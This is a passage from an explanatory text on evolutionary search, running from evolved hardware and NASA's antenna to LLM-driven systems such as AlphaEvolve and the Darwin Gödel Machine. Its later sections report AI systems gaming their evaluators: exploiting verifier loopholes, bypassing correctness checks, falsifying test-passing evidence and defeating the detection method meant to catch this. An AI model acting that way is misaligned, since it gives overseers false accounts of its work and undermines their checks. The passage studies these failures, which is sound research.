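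Research of this kind nearly stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, because the makers of newer chips kept their configuration formats secret. Other engineers eventually worked out the format of a cheap modern chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on it and loaded the result into three more chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. A simple oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on the same family of chips.

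### The oscillator that became a radio

Layzell also built a circuit board on which software could connect transistors in almost any arrangement. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe using it to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so the fitness function also rewarded a strong output signal, even if the signal was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

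Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which happened to be stable enough during the two milliseconds of each test. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, attached to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. These circuits defeated the purpose of the test because they generated no signal of their own and depended on the computers.

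Some circuits depended on other equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because the instrument gave current a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the software reloaded them, but only if it set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%.

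Bird and Layzell see the radio as a new sensor and compare it to the mammalian ear, part of which evolved from bones that supported the jaws of fish. They know of only one earlier device that acquired a sensor in a similar way. In 1958 Gordon Pask grew iron threads in a chemical solution, rewarding useful growth with more current. In about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

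A simulation could not have produced the radio unless its programmer had included radio waves. Bird and Layzell therefore argue that it is practically impossible to evolve truly new sensors in simulation. They are right about signals that a simulation leaves out, but a detailed simulation may contain useful signals that its programmer never noticed.

### NASA's evolved antenna

In the 2000s a NASA team evolved an antenna in simulation for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites, and the antenna later worked in space. It had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm wide and 15 cm high, transmit at 8.47 GHz and receive at 7.21 GHz. At angles between 40° and 80° from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.

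*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings and fitness functions. The genotype was a list of coordinates for the bends in a wire in one algorithm, and a small program in the other, whose instructions to move forward or rotate traced out the wire and could make it branch. The first designs repeated the evolved arm four times around the axis. Standard electromagnetic software calculated how each candidate would radiate, and the fitness functions penalised weak signals in the required directions and power reflected back from the antenna.

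According to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*, the initial design process took about ten hours of computing. The results looked like badly bent paper clips. The team compared one of them with the mission's conventional antenna, a four-wire helix, using a model of the spacecraft that carried two antennas at a time. Two conventional antennas were 38% efficient, and two evolved ones were 93% efficient. The evolved design took about three person-months to develop and prototype, compared with five for the helix.

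While the first antennas were going through flight tests, NASA chose a lower orbit for the satellites. The new orbit also required a signal close to the antenna's axis, where the signals from four identical arms cancel. The team switched to a single arm, adjusted the fitness functions and had a new design in less than a month. NASA launched the satellites on 22 March 2006. The efficiency figures are for the earlier design, so they don't show how much better the antenna that flew was than a conventional one for the new orbit.

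The antenna is less mysterious than Thompson's circuit, because engineers can calculate its behaviour from known physics. But each bend affects the whole radiation pattern, so there is no simple explanation of what any one bend is for.

### Why selection produces opaque designs

Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect one another, and combine them into larger units. As Thompson points out, they need these restrictions to predict what the whole system will do. Designing his circuit on paper would have meant solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Selection works without these equations because it compares the scores of complete circuits.

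A logic gate is a group of transistors that engineers normally use only as a switch, fully on or fully off. The gates in Thompson's circuit also passed through intermediate voltages, and some cells interfered with their neighbours. The fitness function penalised neither effect, so a mutation that increased the interference between two cells could spread if it raised the score, just as one that improved a proper connection could.

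Later mutations build on such accidents. Once a circuit relies on a delay that a neighbouring cell happens to cause, changing that cell can break the circuit, even if the cell has no function of its own. Selection keeps functions separate only when separation raises the score. Tangled circuits that can do a task also probably far outnumber tidy ones, so a search that doesn't favour tidiness is more likely to find a tangled one.

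Thompson's circuit is opaque, but he thinks it uses much less silicon than a human design would, though he admits that a genius might prove him wrong. He also suggests that so few cells mattered because selection tends to favour genotypes whose mutated copies still work, and fewer mutations do harm when fewer cells take part.

The same explanation applies to other searches that select only on results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprises from machine learning, many of them from systems that learn by trial and error. For example, in 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that professional players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped it win the game.

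### Selecting for robustness and modularity

Selection can also produce robust designs if the tests cover a wide range of conditions. Thompson's circuit worked at every temperature at which it had evolved. He therefore planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. He and Layzell later reported evolving a robust tone discriminator using a similar approach.

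Nick Jakobi used a similar method for robots in the 1990s. In his simulations, any feature that might not match reality varied randomly between trials, so only controllers that ignored those features scored well consistently. The evolved controllers also worked on real robots.

An evolved design can still fail in conditions it wasn't tested in. Tech Briefs describes a logic gate that engineers evolved at 27°C. It gave false signals as they heated it towards 180°C. They evolved another gate for 180°C, and proposed covering a wide temperature range with a set of circuits, each for a small part of the range.

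Repeatedly changing the goal can make evolved designs modular. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed and the last two also differed, and the other was to detect when at least one of these pairs differed. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits were usually tangled. When it switched every 20 generations, they evolved a separate module for each pair, because a small change where the modules met was enough to satisfy the new goal. Switching between unrelated goals did not have this effect. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed that penalising connections between simulated neurons also produces modular networks, even with a fixed goal.

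Evolved programs can be readable too, especially when a language model writes the variations in ordinary code.

### Evolved hardware since 2025

Whitley and colleagues note that most hardware evolution now takes place in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. *SPECS* (2026) presents a genetic algorithm that evolves the wiring and component values of analogue circuits together, restricting the wiring so that every candidate is a valid circuit. *Evolution at the Edge* (2025) applies evolution to spiking neural networks that control a combustion engine. The project demonstrated real-time evolution only in simulation, but it also tried simulation-trained networks on a physical engine.

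*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) also aims for hardware that adapts by itself, but uses a trained neural network instead of evolution to adjust the logic gates. The finished gates follow ordinary logic, so engineers can formally verify the circuit. Such verification would not work on Thompson's chip, because ordinary logic leaves out the physical effect that distinguishes the two tones.

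## Language models as the source of variation

Thompson's genetic algorithm changed bits at random and tested about 250,000 circuits. Random changes work much less well on ordinary code, because changing a single character often stops a program from running. Koza's method of swapping branches avoids broken code, but the new branch has no particular connection with what the program is for. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose the changes.

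A language model trained on a lot of code can often infer what a program is for and how a programmer might improve it. Given a slow sorting program, it may substitute a faster textbook method, changing twenty lines that only work together. A random search would almost never make that change. The model also makes many mistakes, so the search automatically runs and scores every proposed program. This is still selection, because selection does not require variation to be random.

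### FunSearch

Google DeepMind published the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023. Its main result concerned cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line (a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the other). In the grid of 6,561 points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, the largest previously known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

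FunSearch evolved a short function that set the priority of each point, rather than the list of points itself. The language model wrote only this function. People wrote the program that went through the points in order of priority and kept each one that did not complete a line. The function's fitness was the size of the resulting set. A short function can describe only fairly regular sets, which makes the search far smaller, and some very large cap sets turned out to be regular.

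*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits of this first system. It evolved one Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. It typically needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models brought no benefit.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines of code in any programming language and typically needs only thousands of samples. The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that tests a candidate and returns one or more scores.

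AlphaEvolve stores candidate programs and their scores in a database. In each round, it draws a parent and a few other programs to serve as inspiration. The draw favours both high scores and variety, using ideas from island models and MAP-Elites.

AlphaEvolve then assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations or research papers. The software can vary the prompts by choosing at random among alternative wordings. A language model can also suggest new instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

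In an illustrative example from Novikov and colleagues, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the parent program, which has 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier version with 79.6%. The language model generates a comment that the network is too simple, along with edits that increase its blocks from three to six and change the training method. Each edit gives a passage from the parent and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole program. The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

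AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. The evaluator can run easy tests first, so that only promising candidates go on to harder ones. Because the search needs relatively few samples, it can use around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

Finally, the new program can enter the database with its scores and become a parent in a later round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high rankings return to the database.

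The user still has to choose an encoding. The evolving program may construct a solution directly, as in FunSearch, or it may search for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for highly symmetric solutions and that search works better for irregular ones.

### Matrix multiplication and other mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49.

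AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly. Over 15 mutations, it improved a program that used gradient descent to search for such methods, and that program found the 48-step one.

Removing one multiplication in 49 matters because the method also works when each entry is a block of a larger matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows six levels of blocks, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the number of multiplications falls by about 12%. The total work may fall by less, or not at all, because such methods need extra additions.

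Google DeepMind called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years for complex matrices. That is true only among methods that also work when the matrix entries are blocks (smaller matrices). When the entries are single numbers, a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 takes 48 multiplications, but it relies on *xy* being equal to *yx*, which isn't generally true of blocks. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

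*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gave a version that uses only fractions instead of complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refined it.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found an 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The percentages come from the company, but other mathematicians can check the constructions.

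### Savings that Google and its customers report

The practical gains are harder to check, because they come from private systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. According to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, Google chose this rule over one from deep reinforcement learning because people could read the code. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. It made an attention program that a compiler had already optimised up to 32.5% faster.

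Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May 2026, gives results from other fields. The following figures all come from the company or its customers.

| Application | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | Earlier version of the same model |
| Planning power flow in a grid | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases | 14% for the same type of model before |
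| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | Error ten times lower | Conventionally optimised circuits |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less data written per storage request | Earlier storage rules |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | The company's earlier optimised routes |

Kohli and Vahdat say in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that the power-grid result came from simulations. The baselines also differ in quality, since a model that finds workable solutions in only 14% of cases leaves more room for improvement than routes that people have optimised for years.

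Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers must supply working code and the measures for judging it.

### Fewer samples and cheaper calls

Other groups have tried to reduce the number of programs a search must test. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source system that does this partly by rejecting proposals too similar to existing programs before testing them. One of its test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Its best total was 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put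 the cost of the published run at about $12 for 150 generations.

This efficiency depended partly on the prompt, which contained expert hints about where to place large and small circles. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with the hints and three times with almost none. It reached the published result in all three runs with the hints but in only one of the other three.

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write up to seven different programs in one call. The number of programs per call rises by two after three consecutive rounds that add nothing to an island's archive, and falls by two after three that all add something. This resembles the one-fifth rule for step sizes. For the same number of tested programs, TurboEvolve made 73.3% fewer model calls than OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and cost 71.3% less. Its average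 best score was better in 13 of 16 comparisons.

On the circle problem, the first program in each set of seven beat its parent in 9.1% of calls, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. Only 14.5% of the first programs produced a valid arrangement of circles. A language model avoids many of the useless changes that a random search would try, but many of its programs can still fail.

### A coding agent as the mutation step

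In AlphaEvolve, the language model cannot test an edit before proposing it. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces this single proposal with a coding agent, a language model that can use programming tools. To produce one mutation, the agent reads documentation and earlier versions, writes code, tests it, looks for the cause of any failure and tries again.

A team at the chip company NVIDIA used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up attention, an operation in which a language model combines information from different words. The agent kept a new version of the code only if its output was correct and it ran at least as fast as before. In seven days it explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. Like the (1+1) EA, this search follows a single line of descent and accepts changes that make no difference to performance. The code's speed also rose in jumps separated by long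 plateaus.

The final program was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which had taken months of expert work. For some short inputs the differences were too small to measure reliably. Chen and colleagues then tried 80 combinations of input size and settings, most of which had not been used in the search. The evolved program beat NVIDIA's library in 68 of them and FlashAttention-4 in 74, so its advantage was not limited to the original tests.

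Given the same running time on three other tasks, the agent produced programs about 31% faster than those of the best earlier evolutionary system. The two systems may have spent different amounts on language models, so the result doesn't show which approach is cheaper. Populations still helped, since eight agents that shared their programs every four hours produced programs 4% to 12.6% faster than the best from eight isolated agents.

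### How people steer the search

Most of these systems run without human intervention, but people may spend a long time preparing the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated requirements and finding scores that led to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted by seeing programs that scored well but didn't provide it.

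Liang, He and colleagues (2026) built *EvoMaestro*, an interface that lets users intervene while a search runs. They first interviewed eight software engineers and researchers, who found it hard to tell from ShinkaEvolve's interface what idea lay behind each program. One member of the research team had been copying evolved code into ChatGPT to ask what it did. EvoMaestro shows these ideas and lets users suggest a change in words, merge programs or stop a branch from evolving. One of the eight doubted that merging by hand was still in the spirit of evolutionary computation.

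In a 12-person study, users understood the search better with EvoMaestro than with ShinkaEvolve's interface and found the work less demanding. This doesn't show that steering the search leads to better programs. An expert can save a search from a dead end, but can also stop a branch that would have succeeded later.

### When a model keeps proposing the same programs

A language model's knowledge of code may also make its mutations less varied. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. They asked a model to mutate a small program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. The programs, written in a simple language that the researchers designed, controlled an agent on a grid.

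They ran 150 such chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 differently worded prompts. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. The researchers also compared the programs' structure, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains repeated an earlier structure. Some chains alternated between two programs. Random mutation of the kind used in genetic programming produced about 270 different programs and 143 structures per chain.

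The wording of the prompt made a large and unpredictable difference. Asking for "a small mutation" gave an average of 1.7 structures in 300 steps, while asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140. Results also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, counting the starting program.

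Such repetition could make it hard for a search to drift across a plateau. But the experiment used a tiny programming language and left out the archives and islands that real systems use to preserve variety. The comparison between models also had only one run per prompt.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem in a search with selection, where their agent sometimes alternated between a fast but incorrect program and a correct but slower one. A supervising process checked for such cycles and suggested new directions. After 24 hours of search without this process, the best program for one task took almost twice as long to run as the best one found with it in the same time. Asking for several programs in one call may also help, since fewer than 2% of the pairs that Yang and colleagues compared within a call were nearly identical.

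### Comparison with repeated sampling

If the language model supplies most of the good ideas, an elaborate evolutionary algorithm may add little. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, puts a random sample of the working ones into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds. This second method has inheritance and variation, but before the final choice it selects only for programs that run.

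The methods used models from the same family, and each had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second method did so on six. The table shows four of the nine problems. Gideoni and colleagues include AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge.

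| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches with earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

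On the last problem, all the methods reached the same value, a slight improvement on the earlier record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that a search could consider a wider class of functions. All three methods they tested reached 0.3482, a much larger improvement than any search had made before. The searches could not have rewritten the problem themselves, because the evaluator was fixed.

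Selection also fails when the scores are noisy. In another test, the candidates were procedures that called a language model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. Every search picked procedures that had been lucky on a small set of questions, and their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better.

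Inheritance may still be useful. In machine-learning competitions, independent sampling did worse than a purpose-built evolutionary system in eight of ten cases, while the method that passed programs on did better than that system in six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per mathematical problem, so small differences may be due to chance. On the sphere problem, all the $20 searches ended far below AlphaEvolve's 593.

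The study weakens claims that a particular evolutionary algorithm caused a discovery. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that another open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. If very different algorithms reach similar scores, the language model and how people pose the problem probably matter more than the details of selection.

### Selection combined with design

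Language models give evolutionary search several of the abilities that Yudkowsky listed as missing from natural selection. They can copy a solution from another program or a textbook. If the prompt includes test results, they can use a failure to decide what to change. They can also change several connected parts at once.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the last ability. The attention program used to check at every step whether a running total needed rescaling, and skipped the calculation if it didn't. The agent removed the check and always rescaled, multiplying by 1 when no change was necessary. This made it safe to replace a slow method of coordinating memory with a faster one, and the agent could make both changes before the program underwent selection. Together, the changes made one kind of attention 8.1% faster.

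In nature, a beneficial mutation often takes hundreds of generations to spread. Here a better program can become the parent of the next one immediately, and the agent kept a new version about every four hours. The model also does part of the designing, and selection removes many of its mistakes, so the contrast between slow selection and fast design doesn't apply to such a system in the same way.

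The search still depends on a fast and accurate automatic test. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that require manual experiments. A candidate may also score well by exploiting a loophole in the test, and a more capable model may be better at finding one.

### When the search speeds up its own training

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has shortened Gemini's training by 1%, so it has helped to produce its own successors. Google also uses it to design the chips that Gemini runs on, and a new chip includes one of its circuit changes. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models. A better model could therefore find more ways to speed up training, which would help to train a still better one.

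The savings published so far are small. If making an operation 23% faster shortens training by 1%, that operation took only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than about 5%. For comparison, at the growth rate of 3.6-fold a year mentioned earlier, the computation available for training increases by 1% in about three days.

Many such savings could add up, and the engineering time saved may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve optimises an operation in days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Researchers could then try more ideas for the next model. But the loop accelerates only if models get better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Chen and colleagues saw diminishing returns within a week, though their agent's language model did not improve during that time.

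## When selection rewards the wrong thing

An evolutionary search keeps candidates that score well, whether or not they do what its designers wanted. Sometimes a flawed fitness function gives high scores to candidates that don't do the job. Layzell's "oscillators", for example, merely amplified radio signals from nearby computers. But even an accurate fitness function may select a system whose own aims differ from the criterion that selected it. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet many people use contraception. Researchers have documented many cases of exploited fitness functions, but they still dispute what the human case implies for AI.

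### High scores for the wrong behaviour

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and measured fitness as average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly moved them quickly. Some added a somersault to get further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began.

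Fixing a fitness function can open another loophole. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and some creatures scored almost ten times higher. These creatures were long poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

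GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, measured each candidate repair's fitness by the number of tests it passed. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test function then gave every candidate a perfect score.

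Charles Ofria had a similar problem with self-copying programs. He wanted to prevent them from evolving faster replication, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, but the programs evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

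None of this requires intelligence. A tall body that falls over is much easier to evolve than joints that move in coordination, so the search is likely to find it first. Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from the collection how often such failures happen. But they think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

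### How selection magnifies errors in the score

Even small, random errors in a fitness function matter more as the search gets stronger. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so each supplies half of a score on average. The top scorer is therefore worth only about 2.3, while selecting by true value would have found a candidate worth about 3.2.

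If the standard deviations of value and error are *σ_V* and *σ_E*, the expected true value of a candidate with score *S* is

$$E[V \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,S$$

When the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the true values, only a tenth of a high score reflects true value, on average. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 10.2 but has a true value of about 1.0, both measured in standard deviations of the true values.

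This is one form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.

Further search is still worthwhile in this case. The top scorer among a million candidates has a score of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4, so the true value grows along with the overestimate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the true value keeps growing without limit if the error is independent of it, large errors are sufficiently rare, and true value has no upper limit.

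A loophole instead produces rare but enormous errors. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, and the remaining one triggers a fault that adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000 points. True values follow the same bell curve as before and are independent of the fault.

| Candidates tested | True value of winner with bell-curve errors | Chance that the winner exploits the rare fault | True value of winner with the rare fault |
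|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The evaluator with the rare fault is better for a small search, but in a large one its winner is worth no more than a candidate picked at random. Someone who tested it on ten candidates would usually notice nothing wrong. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about measures that work in the normal range and fail outside it.

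*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for errors that follow a power law, in which very large values are much more common than on a bell curve. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, a higher score among the top scores tends to mean a lower true value. These calculations assume that error and value are independent, which is often false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme errors and extreme true values are both rare, and gives an example in which overoptimisation occurs when extreme errors are common.

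Evolution can be worse than the independent sampling in the table because offspring inherit exploits. The descendants of one exploiting candidate can soon take over the population, and the search then starts to improve the exploit.

### Loopholes found by language models

When a language model writes the mutations, the search can find loopholes that random changes would almost never hit on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's work on 67 mathematical problems. Some verifiers checked only a limited number of points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. A verifier that checks only whole numbers, for example, would accept cos(2π*x*), which equals 1 at every whole number but −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes came from evaluators that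 relied on answers from cheap language models. The search also sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions because they were more stable.

In one case Georgiev and colleagues could rule out such errors. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system derived a proof that it worked, and a third translated the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. This was possible only because the proof was fairly elementary.

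One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had to deal with a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which stored results a language model should keep when memory is limited. The evaluator didn't check that a program kept the permitted number, and the search exploited the omission. The researchers added the check and reran the tests. In another run, the best program had changed code that was supposed to be locked, so they discarded it and reported an earlier one. The default prompt hadn't specified which code the language model could change.

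Such errors can reach published results. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI claimed that its evolutionary system had made common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside researchers could not confirm the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

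*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tries to measure how often language-model agents raise a score without achieving its purpose, which is usually called reward hacking. The study compared the scores the agents could see with their results on hidden tasks. Visible scores improved without any real gain in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve other algorithms. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100, as one would expect if stronger search finds more errors in the score.

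These figures probably include some ordinary overfitting as well as exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a stricter test for overoptimisation, in which the visible score must rise while independently measured performance falls. Often performance does improve, but by less than the score suggests. Researchers at Google used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the evolved designs improved less on test data than their scores during the search had suggested.

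Language models may also reason about an exploit before using it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The evaluator matters even more when the evolving program is an AI agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests and selection.

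Each agent consisted of a language model and the software around it, including its tools, instructions and working procedure. The search changed the software but not the model's parameters. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.

In each iteration, the search picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined the logs of its own tests, proposed one new feature and added it to its own code. The resulting agent attempted ten programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising agents attempted 200 in total. Every agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Since rewriting an agent is a programming task, Zhang and colleagues expected agents that were better at programming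 to produce better offspring.

After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, up from 20% for the first agent. Its new features included the ability to replace a chosen passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and select the best. These features also helped other language models. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, rose from 19% with the original software to 59.5% with the evolved version.

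Luck can't explain a gain of 30 points. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20%, the luckiest would score only about 7 points above that on 200 tasks. But selection did inflate the scores on Polyglot, a test with several programming languages. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% of the full set, while the original agent solved about 14% of each.

Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive were useful. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the search kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that always built on the best agent would have missed this route.

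Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents falsified evidence that their code had passed tests. When the researchers selected against this behaviour, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the detection method instead. The paper says the developers noticed this because the archive records every change. Zhang and colleagues also found such exploits more often when agents could see the code that checked for the problem.

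### Successors and remedies

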